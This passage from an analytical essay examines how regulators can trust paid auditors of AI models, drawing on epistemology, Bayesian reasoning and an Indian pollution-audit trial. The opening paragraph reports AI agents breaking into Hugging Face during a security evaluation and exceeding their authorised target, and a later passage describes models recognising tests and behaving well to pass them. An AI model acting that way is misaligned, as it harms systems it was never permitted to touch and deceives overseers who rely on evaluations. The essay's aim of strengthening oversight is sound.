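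A plan registered early can also miss behaviour that nobody had thought to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated the incident, and OpenAI then built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. An auditor working from a plan registered in June would probably not have had this test. The 100-task test has the same gap, because it measures whether a model can break into a server, not whether it would attack one without permission.

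### Discretion and how to record it

The best reason to give auditors discretion is that attackers do not follow agreed steps. The Frontier Model Forum argues that adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards, can reveal weaknesses that a test agreed in advance might miss. During the 100 tasks, an auditor might notice that the model was refusing some tasks it seemed able to do, or that it kept getting stuck because it lacked one common tool. A good tester would investigate, but an auditor bound to the four procedures would only report the result of 14.

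Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process in which auditors can still choose their methods, define their own measures and change the scope as problems emerge. They worry that auditing could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

A biased auditor could use this freedom to look where problems are unlikely to be found, but auditors can record how they use their discretion, and others can review the record. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet takes a similar position on benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built specially for the test but accepts general settings available to all users, even if they differ between developers, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Anyone comparing Astra's scores of 70.3% and 100% can then see that the setups differed and decide which one matters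 for their purpose.

For a safety audit, the record would need to include every prompt and tool the auditor tried, the time spent on each, all the scores, and the reason for any change of plan. A second team could then question the choices or repeat some of the work. The Forum says that teams repeating a developer's tests usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. They often find errors in the original test or find that small changes to the prompt alter the result. Repeating a test exactly is difficult because the second team needs a nearly identical model and full documentation, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

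A complete record would still leave out whatever the auditor never tried. If the auditor gave up after three mediocre prompts, the reviewer would need considerable skill to know what a determined tester would have tried next.

The parties could limit the damage a biased auditor can do by letting the auditor add to the fixed test but not remove anything from it. The auditor would first run the test exactly as registered, and could then add attempts, tools and tasks. It would report both the fixed score and the best result it obtained by any method. A biased auditor could still make a poor effort on the additions, but it could not use its discretion to lower the fixed score.

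## Can following a procedure justify believing the result?

Suppose the auditor runs the registered 100-task test, discards nothing and reports that the model solved 14 tasks. The regulator cannot repeat the test or establish that the auditor was independent, but it may still have warrant for the result, meaning good reason to rely on it, whether or not it is true. A procedure can give good warrant for the finding that this model solved 14 tasks under these steps, but very little for the broader conclusion the regulator needs, which is that the model would be of little use to someone attacking real computers.

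### What agreement can settle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls classified procedures by whether anything outside them determines the right outcome. Nothing does in a game of chance, where any final division of the money is fair if the players bet freely and nobody cheats. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. A criminal trial has an independent standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice because no procedure is certain to reach the right outcome. Occasionally a procedure can guarantee it, as when people who want equal slices of a cake have whoever cuts it take the last slice.

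A safety audit is like the trial. Whether a model can break into a hospital's network depends on the model and the network, not on what a developer and an auditor agree. If the parties honestly agreed on one attempt per task, 14 is the correct score under their protocol, but attackers can still try each task ten times.

Agreement on a procedure can settle whether a developer is allowed to release a model. If the rules permit release of any model that scores below 20 on an agreed test, a score of 14 gives the developer permission, and it could fairly complain if the regulator lowered the limit afterwards. Agreement can also be some evidence that a test is good. When a developer and one of its critics accept the same test, each has had a reason to look for flaws that would help the other. A developer and an auditor it pays have no such opposing interests. Justification for believing that the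 model is safe therefore has to come from a connection between the procedure and the facts about the model.

### Reliable processes

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs, a theory known as reliabilism. He arrived at it by noticing that people regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, and as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to the truth. The theory also explains why some beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one far away. Goldman did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false.

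A person can be justified in believing the result of a reliable process without being able to show that the process is reliable. Goldman gives the example of someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has forgotten what it was. The belief is still justified, even though the person could not defend it. By the same reasoning, a regulator could be justified in believing an audit report without establishing that the auditor was independent, provided that reports produced in that way are generally true. A lack of independence matters only if it makes the reports less accurate.

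Goldman limited his theory, with some hesitation, to processes inside the believer's nervous system, so applying it to an audit extends it. His account of reasoning carries over well. Because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions, he required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. The conclusion is then justified only if the premises were. The regulator's step from "14 tasks solved" to "below the limit of 20" is about as reliable as reasoning can be, but it doesn't justify the conclusion if developers often give auditors a weaker version of the model than the one they release.

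Goldman also added a condition about evidence that the believer ignores. He imagined Jones, whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that time are not genuine. The memories are accurate, but Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, so he is not justified in still believing them. Similarly, a regulator with good evidence that developers' payments distort audit reports cannot ignore it just because this auditor happens to be honest. Goldman's condition covers only evidence the believer already has and does not require anyone to collect more. This seems too lenient for a regulator that could demand the auditor's contract but never does.

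One of Goldman's suggestions would suit audits badly. To deal with an imaginary world in which a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, he considered judging a process only by how well it works where nobody has purposely arranged things to fit or contradict people's beliefs. By that standard, an audit protocol would count as reliable if it worked on developers who never tried to game it, but the regulator needs to know how well it works on developers who do try.

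### Which process has to be reliable?

A single event happens only once, so only kinds of process have error rates. But every event belongs to many kinds. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who sees a maple tree through a window. Smith is using vision, which is fairly reliable. She is also recognising a maple by its typical appearance, which is more reliable, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, though this obstruction is transparent. Reliabilists must say which of these kinds determines whether her belief is justified. Goldman had already noticed this difficulty, pointing out that a kind with only one instance is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

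The same problem arises for the 100-task report. Suppose investigators later determined what 200 audited models could do and compared this with the auditors' reports.

| Description of the process | Audits | Correct reports | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| This protocol | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| This protocol, run by an auditor the developer paid | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| This protocol, run by a paid auditor after the developer had announced a launch date | 10 | 5 | 50% |
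| This protocol, run by this auditor on this model | 1 | Not yet known | 0% or 100% |

All four descriptions could be true of the report on the regulator's desk, and reliabilism does not determine which figure applies. Conee and Feldman argue that a solution to this problem must use a principle to select the relevant kind of process, rather than choosing case by case. It must also fit sensible judgements about which beliefs are justified, and must not use some other standard, such as the quality of the evidence, and call it reliability. They consider selecting the kind by everyday categories, habits of mind and scientific classifications, and call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

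Bishop responds that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, so it is not a special reason to reject reliabilism. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats the problem as partly empirical, because it matters how often people agree when they assess reliability. They may well agree about Smith and her tree, but they are less likely to agree about a paid audit, since the developer would prefer to judge it by the protocol's record and a critic by the record of paid auditors.

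Even without a general solution, a regulator can use the narrowest description for which it has reasonable evidence, taking account of features likely to change the error rate, such as who paid for the audit, and ignoring others, such as the day of the week. Ten audits are too few to settle the matter, but the developer could not insist on the 90% figure when everyone knows who paid. In practice, the regulator would have no such table, because people seldom find out afterwards what an audited model could have done.

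When auditors follow an agreed protocol, it matters less how the regulator describes the auditing process. If paid and unpaid auditors who follow the protocol would produce equally accurate reports, the regulator can rely on the protocol's overall record without considering who paid. Under reliabilism, a good protocol therefore produces accurate reports whoever runs it. A regulator could test whether payment matters by having auditors with different funders assess the same models. Matching scores would suggest that the funding made no difference, but all the scores could still be too low.

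### Claims that stand until challenged

The philosophers Michael Williams and Robert Brandom start from how people ask for and give reasons. In their view, someone who makes a claim under the accepted rules of a practice is entitled to it by default and has to defend it only against a proper challenge. Williams compares this with a legal system that presumes people innocent. A proper challenge gives a specific reason to think that the claim is false or that the person making it is unreliable. Repeatedly asking "How do you know?" does not qualify, and if it did, the questions would never end.

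Brandom adds that a person who asserts something allows others to repeat it and takes responsibility for defending it. A regulator that relies on the score of 14 can therefore refer its critics to the auditor. This works only if the auditor is free to answer them, so a contract that bars the auditor from discussing its methods removes part of the regulator's reason for relying on the report.

An auditor owes no special reply to a critic who says only that auditors are human and this one might have been biased. A fee from the developer is a more specific reason for doubt, especially if there is evidence that such fees are associated with favourable results. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug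 companies. Part of the gap may reflect which drugs the companies chose to fund, but someone who knows these figures still has good reason to ask a company-funded researcher for more than a bare conclusion.

A known conflict of interest therefore means that the auditor is no longer entitled to be believed by default, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong. The auditor can try to regain that entitlement by showing that the fee could not have affected the score. A registered task list and complete server logs might be enough to defend the finding of 14, but not the claim that attackers could get little more out of the model, which depends on the auditor's judgement of its own effort.

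Default entitlement also works badly when one side holds most of the information. Contracts between developers and auditors are usually confidential, so outsiders may be unable to find the specific reason they need to challenge a report, and a developer could protect it from challenge by disclosing less. Ziobrowski, in *Struktury uzasadniania*, calls Williams's account novel and valuable but doubts whether it describes how justification ought to be structured. Audit rules can correct some of this imbalance. A regulator could require every report to state the auditor's fee, any earlier auditors and all departures from the audit plan, and could treat an omission as a reason for doubt. It could also reverse the default, as medicines regulators do when they require evidence that a drug is safe before approving it.

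### Trusting a speaker

The report is a kind of testimony for anyone who cannot run the test, and philosophers disagree about how much a hearer needs to know about a speaker. Elizabeth Fricker holds that a hearer must have positive grounds for thinking the speaker sincere and competent. C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge require less. According to Burge's Acceptance Principle, which Goldman quotes, people are entitled to accept what others present to them as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that entitlement in this sense often depends on facts the believer need not understand or even be able to recognise.

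The main argument for the generous view is that people learn most of what they know from others, and nobody has personally checked enough of it to show that testimony is generally reliable. If trust required such proof, people would know very little. Goldman is not wholly convinced. He suggests that young children get good evidence early on that testimony is reliable, because they can see that adults are usually talking about things in front of them, such as a toy under the piano.

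Goldman leaves the dispute open but stresses that, on either view, information about the speaker can make a great difference. Someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed might reasonably believe a voice that describes the passing traffic. If he looked up and saw that the speaker was blindfolded, he would no longer have any reason to believe it. An auditor who has tested a model only with its safety filters on is not much better placed to vouch for what it could do without them than the blindfolded speaker is to describe the traffic.

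Fricker and Burge could agree that a regulator should be wary of an auditor with a known conflict of interest. If the auditor's ties are unknown, Burge's principle would let the regulator accept the report, but Fricker's would not. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that lacking good grounds to trust someone is different from having good grounds to distrust them, and asks what people should think when they don't know which experts are biased.

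Fricker's rule seems better suited to a regulator. Default trust is plausible largely because ordinary life would be impossible without it, but a regulator can easily do without a safety report from an unknown auditor, since it can ask questions or delay the release. Unlike a stranger on the street, the auditor was also chosen by the developer, perhaps because it seemed likely to be lenient. Under Fricker's rule, a protocol would have to produce evidence about the auditor as well as the model, including how well the auditor performs when others know the right answer.

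The regulator may have two reports to choose between. Suppose a second auditor, not paid by the developer, gives the model more attempts and reports 31. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide which of two experts to believe: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments, interests and biases, and track records. Arguments can help even a regulator that cannot follow the technical details. If the second auditor answers every objection and the first leaves several unanswered, Goldman would treat this as a sign, though not proof, that the second knows more. He warns that skilled debaters can give the same impression.

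Counting the experts on each side is less safe. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds no evidence if that expert would be just as likely to agree with the first when the first was wrong, for example 80% of the time in either case. The clearest example is a follower who repeats whatever a guru says. An organisation that endorses an audit after reading only its summary adds little more evidence. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions more broadly whether laypeople can reliably reach better justified judgements in this way.

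Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople today cannot tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. An astronomer whose predictions keep coming true must have some special knowledge. Predictions about AI models are harder to check. If an auditor calls a model dangerous and the developer withholds it, people may never find out whether the auditor was right. If the auditor calls it harmless, the public may learn otherwise only if investigators can trace an attack to the model.

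### A record of clean reports

An auditor might nevertheless point to 30 earlier reports, each of which found a model below the developer's limit, and to the absence of any known mistake. Jonathan Vogel's bootstrapping objection to reliabilism (2000) explains why this may be worth very little. As Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne learns her car's fuel level by reading the gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe so either way. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank holds that much fuel, and notes that the gauge was right. After many days she concludes from its perfect record that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way.

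A reader could build a record for the auditor in the same way:

1. The auditor reports that the first model is below the limit.
2. The reader believes the report and concludes that the first model is below the limit.
3. The reader compares this conclusion with the report and finds that the report was correct.
4. The reader repeats this for the other 29 models.
5. The reader infers that the auditor is reliable.

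The reasoning is absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. If reliabilism is true and the auditor is reliable, the reader is justified in believing each report, and the rest appears to follow by simple logic and ordinary generalisation. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen 2010) shows that the problem affects any theory under which people can be justified in believing a source without first having reason to think it reliable. Default trust in testimony faces the same objection.

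One possible reply is to accept the conclusion that the reader has learned that the auditor is reliable. Cohen rejects this because the reader could have known before starting that every report would seem correct, and a test that the auditor was bound to pass cannot confirm that the auditor is reliable. He allows that a run without contradictions is slight evidence of reliability, since an erratic source might have contradicted itself. But an auditor who always got low scores through lack of effort would also be consistent.

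Vogel's remedy is to prohibit using a method to establish its own reliability. Cohen argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a trustworthy authority guaranteed that any auditor with 30 correct reports was reliable. Vogel allows the reader to believe that the 30 reports were correct, so the reader could combine that belief with the guarantee and conclude that the auditor is reliable. If the prohibition covers this case, it forbids an obvious deduction from justified beliefs. If it covers only generalisation from past cases, the reader can still reach the absurd result. Cohen also finds it odd that a method could establish its own perfect record but not its own reliability.

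Jonathan Weisberg proposes a different restriction, that people may not use an intermediate conclusion to reach something that their original evidence does not support. Thirty documents that read "below the limit" are not evidence that their author is reliable, even if a reader first concludes from them that the models were below the limit. This seems to describe the problem with the auditor's record well. Cohen objects that, under this restriction, a person could know that a card looks red and is red but could not conclude that its apparent colour matches its real one.

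Cohen thinks that none of the steps is faulty. If people may infer that a card is red from its looking red, they can also reason before seeing it that if it looks red, it will be red. They therefore have some reason to trust their eyesight from the beginning, and looking at more cards gives them no more reason to. Cohen admits that getting a reason to believe such a thing without making any observation seems a bit like a conjuring trick. It is easier to accept for eyesight, which people can hardly avoid trusting, than for a firm that a developer has just hired. Cohen's account implies that a reader should be no more confident in the auditor after 30 unchecked reports than before the first.

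Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, defends reliabilism by arguing that the objection depends on too crude an idea of reliability. A reliabilist might also point out that comparing reports with themselves is a poor way to assess auditors, since an auditor who wrote "below the limit" every time without running a test would get a perfect record.

None of these philosophers thinks that Roxanne has found out that her gauge works, but she could easily check it by putting a dipstick in the tank. A regulator could similarly check an auditor by having it test a model of known ability, though this can expose bias as well as incompetence only if the auditor does not recognise the model. Once someone else had established that a model could solve 35 of the tasks, the regulator might arrange for a developer to submit it as if it were the developer's next product. If the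 auditor reported 14, the regulator would have important evidence that it was biased or incompetent. If it reported about 35, that would be evidence that it was accurate under the usual commercial pressure.

### Criticism from people with different biases

The philosopher of science Helen Longino looks for objectivity in a community rather than in any one unbiased person. Evidence supports a conclusion only given background assumptions, and personal interests can influence which assumptions people make. Longino therefore asks "what protects knowledge from being the arbitrary expression of subjective desires" (quoted in Levisohn, 2001), and answers that scientists criticise one another. People who do not share an assumption are more likely to notice it and demand a defence of it.

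This applies to the 100-task report. The developer and the auditor may both assume that one attempt at each task is enough, so replacing the auditor with a more honest one might not help. A security researcher who routinely tries the same attack dozens of times would probably object to that assumption immediately.

Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists Longino's four conditions for effective criticism: established places for criticism, shared public standards that critics refer to, a community that responds to critics, and equal intellectual authority among qualified people. An audit protocol would meet these conditions better if it required the auditor to publish the steps and full results, gave outsiders time to object, and required the auditor and the developer to answer in writing. Outsiders would include rival evaluators and people who expect AI to be dangerous.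 Their bias might make them a poor choice as the only auditors, but it gives them a reason to look for mistakes that a friendly auditor would miss.

These conditions are hard to meet in AI. If the tasks are secret, most critics cannot examine them, and if a developer decides who may use the model, its critics do not have equal authority. The regulator could let a small group of reviewers see the confidential material, but a small group is less likely to include someone with the right objection. The reviewers might also share biases, for example if they all depended on the same few companies for access. Criticism also takes time. A scientific community can argue about a result for years, but a regulator may have only weeks before the launch, when the report has not yet survived any criticism.

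Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity is only agreement among people about context-dependent standards. If so, a large and diverse group could agree and still be wrong about what a model can do, just as a developer and auditor could. How serious this is for audits depends largely on what the critics are allowed to do. Critics who can only read the report may argue that one attempt per task was too few, but critics who can run the model can make ten attempts at each task and see whether the score rises.

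## How much should a favourable result count if the auditor may be biased?

A regulator that has to decide before outside critics can run the model may have only a report from an auditor it does not fully trust. It can use probability theory to work out how much the report should still count. In the 100-task case, let a "pass" be a report that the model solved fewer than 20 tasks, and let an "unsafe" model be one that would seriously help someone attack real computers.

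Suppose the regulator starts 70% sure that the model is safe, which is odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a safe model passes divided by the probability that an unsafe one does. If an honest test passes 95% of safe models (s = 0.95) and 10% of unsafe ones (f = 0.10), the ratio is 9.5, and a pass should make the regulator about 96% sure.

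Now let e be the chance that the auditor would force a pass whatever the model did and that the procedure would let it. A model can then pass in two ways. Either the auditor forces the pass, with probability e, or the auditor does not and the model passes an honest test, with probability (1 − e)s if it is safe and (1 − e)f if it is unsafe. The factor becomes:

(e + (1 − e)s) / (e + (1 − e)f)

At e = 0.2 this is 0.96/0.28, or about 3.4.

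| e | Factor for a pass | Chance the model is safe after a pass | Highest possible factor (1/e) | Chance it is safe if the test were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 96% | No limit | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.6 | 94% | 20 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 89% | 5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 81% | 2 | 82% |

The drop from 96% to 89% means that the chance the regulator has approved an unsafe model more than doubles, from about 4% to 11%. Nearly all of this change comes from unsafe models passing more often. A one-in-five chance of a forced pass raises their pass rate from 10% to 28%, but it raises the rate for safe models only from 95% to 96%, because most of them would pass anyway.

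### Why a better test cannot make up for a doubtful auditor

The fourth column of the table follows from the fact that the factor cannot exceed 1/e, however good the test is. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the bottom is at least e because an unsafe model passes at least as often as the auditor forces a pass. At e = 0.2, a much better test that passed 99% of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones would raise the factor only from 3.4 to 4.8. With an honest auditor, the same test would give a factor of 99.

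*How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) applies the same formula to DNA evidence. There, f is the chance that an unrelated person has the same profile, and e is the chance that the laboratory reports a match by mistake. Suppose only one person in a billion has the profile, but police found the suspect by searching a database and the odds that he left the sample were initially 1 to 1,000. If the laboratory never makes mistakes, a match raises the odds to a million to one that he left it. If the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 10,000 comparisons, the odds are only 10 to 1, and if it does so once in 100, he probably did not leave the sample. Juries usually heard how rare the profile was, but rarely how often the laboratory reported false matches.

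Thompson and his co-authors also warn against assuming that a 1% rate of false matches makes 99% of reported matches true. The regulator would make the same mistake by assuming that 95% of passes from an auditor with an e of 0.05 are correct. If the regulator had thought the model only 20% likely to be safe, a pass from this auditor would raise that to about 62%.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies an equivalent formula to medical research, with a bias term, u, in place of e. Ioannidis defined bias broadly, to include faults in design, analysis and presentation as well as deliberate manipulation, and argued that flexible methods and financial interests both increase it. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that even a study with no chance errors cannot make a finding more than 50% credible unless u is below the prior odds that the finding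 is true. For the regulator who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, no test could make the model more likely safe than not unless e were below 0.25.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that using a fixed bias term and counting only whether a result was "significant" left almost no study able to provide strong evidence. The same issue arises in audits, because the ceiling of 1/e applies to a bare pass, while a report that gives the score can be stronger evidence. An auditor who discards awkward tasks until the score drops below 20 will tend to stop at 18 or 19, so a score of 6 is harder to explain by bias. Suppose honest tests give scores below 10 to half of safe models and 1% of unsafe ones, and only a tenth of forced passes are that low. At e = 0.2, a score below 10 then has a factor of 15, three times the ceiling for a bare pass. Knowing the score does not help if the auditor gets low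 scores by making little effort, since that could produce a 6 as easily as a 19.

### A fail keeps its weight

If the only possible bias favours the developer, a model fails only when the auditor does not force a pass and the model fails an honest test. The probability of this is (1 − e) × 0.90 for an unsafe model and (1 − e) × 0.05 for a safe one. The (1 − e) cancels in the ratio, so a fail multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 18, however likely the auditor is to force a pass. The regulator who was 70% sure the model was safe should be only about 11% sure after a fail. Bias does make fails rarer, since at e = 0.2 an unsafe model fails 72% of the time instead of 90%.

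In political science, Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, follows a 1985 model by Calvert in arguing that a leader can learn something from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation that a neutral adviser could not provide. The same could be true of an auditor who passes borderline models and fails only the blatantly dangerous ones. A fail from that auditor would suggest a worse model than a fail from a neutral auditor.

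But auditors also care about their reputations. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who may be honest or may always push for the same decision. If the adviser does not expect to be consulted again, advice against the suspected bias is fully believable, because only an honest adviser would give it. An adviser who hopes to be consulted again has a reason to give such advice even when it is wrong, since it always improves their reputation. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice conveys no information. An auditor accused of being soft on developers might likewise fail a safe model to prove its toughness. If there is a 5% chance of a forced fail alongside the 20% chance of a forced pass, the factor for a fail drops from 18 to about 8.3. An auditor who was convinced that AI is dangerous could have the same effect.

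### What agreed steps are worth

The value of e depends on both the auditor and the procedure. If there is a 20% chance that the auditor is biased, and a biased auditor can always get a pass, e is 0.2 and the factor for a pass is 3.4. Even a perfect test could not raise that factor above 5. If fixed task lists, published logs and a ban on discarding tasks mean that a biased auditor can force a pass only a quarter of the time, and otherwise has to report the honest result, e falls to 0.05 and the factor rises to about 6.6, although the regulator has learned nothing new about the auditor's independence.

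Strict steps may also make the test worse, for example by stopping a good auditor from following up a suspicious refusal. More unsafe models would then pass even when the auditor is honest, which raises f. With e at 0.05, the strict procedure remains the better choice until f reaches about 0.24. Above that, the regulator would do better with the looser procedure, despite its greater risk of bias.

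### Second opinions

A second pass is worth more if the first auditor's bias, if any, tells the regulator nothing about the second's. It also matters whether the second audit uses a different test. If both use the same 100 tasks, an unsafe model that passes because the tasks are badly chosen will pass twice. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give formulas for all four combinations, which at e = 0.2 produce these factors for two passes:

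| | Same test | Different tests with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same auditor | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Auditors with unrelated biases | 7.0 | 11.8 |

Claveau and Grenier prove that, other things being equal, two favourable reports always provide more support if the sources' reliability is independent. Using a different test doesn't always help. If an honest test passed only 60% of safe models, two passes from one auditor on different tests would give a factor of 2.3, slightly below the 2.4 from repeating one test.

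A long run of passes from one auditor can become less convincing as it grows. An honest test fails a safe model one time in 20, so ten different tests should produce at least one fail about 40% of the time even if the model is safe. Ten straight passes therefore begin to suggest that the auditor is forcing them. At e = 0.2, the ten passes together have a factor of just under 3.4, slightly less than the factor for a single pass.

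Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police identity parades. They assumed that an honest witness picks out a guilty suspect about half the time, and that a badly run parade leads 90% of witnesses to the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If one parade in 100 is badly run and the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain. They linked this to an ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit if it voted unanimously to convict.

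The factor reaches 11.8 only if the auditors' biases are unrelated. Their biases would be related if both were firms hoping for more work from the same developer, or if both were AI auditors built on the same underlying model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) shows that adding more auditors built on the same model cannot remove the errors they share.

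The regulator also has to see every report. Suppose a developer can hire up to three honest auditors, whose tests err independently, and publishes only the first pass. An unsafe model has about a 27% chance of getting at least one pass, and a safe model is almost certain to get one. The published pass then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by about 3.7 instead of 9.5. Hiding the other reports therefore weakens the evidence almost as much as a one-in-five chance that the auditor is biased.

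### When the developer chooses the question

Even an honest auditor's pass can provide almost no evidence of safety if the test is bad. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of the evidence from a clean result on 520 harmful prompts. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000, the unsafe model has about a 59% chance of a clean result and the acceptable one about 77%. A clean result therefore raises the odds that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe by a factor of only 1.3. If both rates were ten times higher, the factor would be about 14.

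For rare harms, adding prompts soon becomes impractical, so Kaur proposes a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. If skilled attackers could get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt would have a factor of 9. A model that recognises the test can defeat it by behaving well. According to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), an AI should be unable to tell a well-designed evaluation from real use. If half of all unsafe models recognised the original 100-task test and behaved well during it, f would rise from 0.10 to 0.55, and a pass from an honest auditor would have a factor of about 1.7. That is slightly lower than the factor when no model recognises the test but the auditor has a 50% chance of forcing a pass.

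A developer may prefer a weak test. Suppose the regulator approves any model it is at least 90% sure is safe, and is 70% sure before the audit. To win approval, a pass must be at least about 3.9 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the developer had to use an honest auditor but could design any test it liked, its best choice would be a test that passed every safe model and about 26% of unsafe ones. Each pass would then leave the regulator exactly 90% sure that the model was safe. Economists call this kind of problem Bayesian persuasion.

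Doubt about the auditor limits which tests the developer can choose. At e = 0.2, forced passes account for most of the 26%, so the developer needs a test that, when run honestly, passes no more than about 7% of unsafe models. If e is above 0.26, even a perfect test cannot satisfy the regulator, and the developer has no reason to pay for a good one.

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, show that such doubt can benefit the reader. In their example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The firm initially gives the economy an even chance of being good. If the bank is certain to report honestly, the leader asks for a vague report, and the firm expects the same profit, 1/4, as it would without one. If there is a one-in-three chance that the leader will dictate the result, only a fully revealing report can persuade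 the firm to make a large investment, so the leader asks for one. Good news then makes the firm 75% sure of a good economy. Its odds triple, which is exactly the 1/e ceiling, and its expected profit rises to 1/3. If the bank were any less independent, no report could persuade the firm to make the large investment, and the leader would do best to provide no information.

Developers who must publish every result may still benefit from choosing the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2025) find that, under certain conditions, a sender who designs the experiments does as well when free to withhold results as when committed to revealing them. A regulator that chose the tasks itself would take that choice away from the developer.

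### Where a value for e could come from

The regulator cannot learn e from any of these calculations. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because they find too little evidence on the alternatives to payment by the audited company, such as payment by insurers or from an industry levy.

To weigh a single report, the regulator needs only the average value of e, the chance of a forced pass. If e is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, its average is 0.2, and the right factor for a pass is 3.4. Averaging the factors for the two cases, 9.5 and 2.1, would give 5.8 and overstate the evidence. If developers with something to hide look for more compliant auditors, however, the regulator needs separate averages for safe and unsafe models. With a 10% chance of a forced pass for safe models and 30% for unsafe ones, the factor is about 2.6.

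Thompson and his co-authors describe blind tests, in which a laboratory handles samples without knowing that they are a check, as reputedly the best source of information about error rates. A pilot study in the United States found such tests possible but "fraught with problems", and estimated that two a year for each of 150 DNA laboratories would cost between $450,000 and about $3 million. A blind test of an AI auditor would use a disguised model so capable that any honest test would fail it. For the regulator to be 95% confident that e was below 0.05, the auditor would have to fail 59 such models in a row. Because so few developers could submit them, the auditor would notice long before the fifty-ninth, so the regulator would probably have to start from the record of paid auditors in other industries.

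## What do auditors report when the audited firm pays them?

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, which provides a check on what they reported. All the auditors followed the same measurement rules, but only some worked for the plants they audited, so the trial comes close to directly testing whether a prescribed procedure is enough to make audits accurate.

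Since 1996, a High Court order has required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and sends a report in a fixed format to the plant and the state regulator. Each reading is a number that someone else could check, the kind of factual result the IAASB considered unlikely to be open to bias. The scheme also had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

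Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and some reports were said to sell for as little as 10,000 rupees ($200). Taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably had not taken the readings they reported.

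### The Gujarat trial

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
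4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still paid their own auditors, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and repeated readings in both groups.

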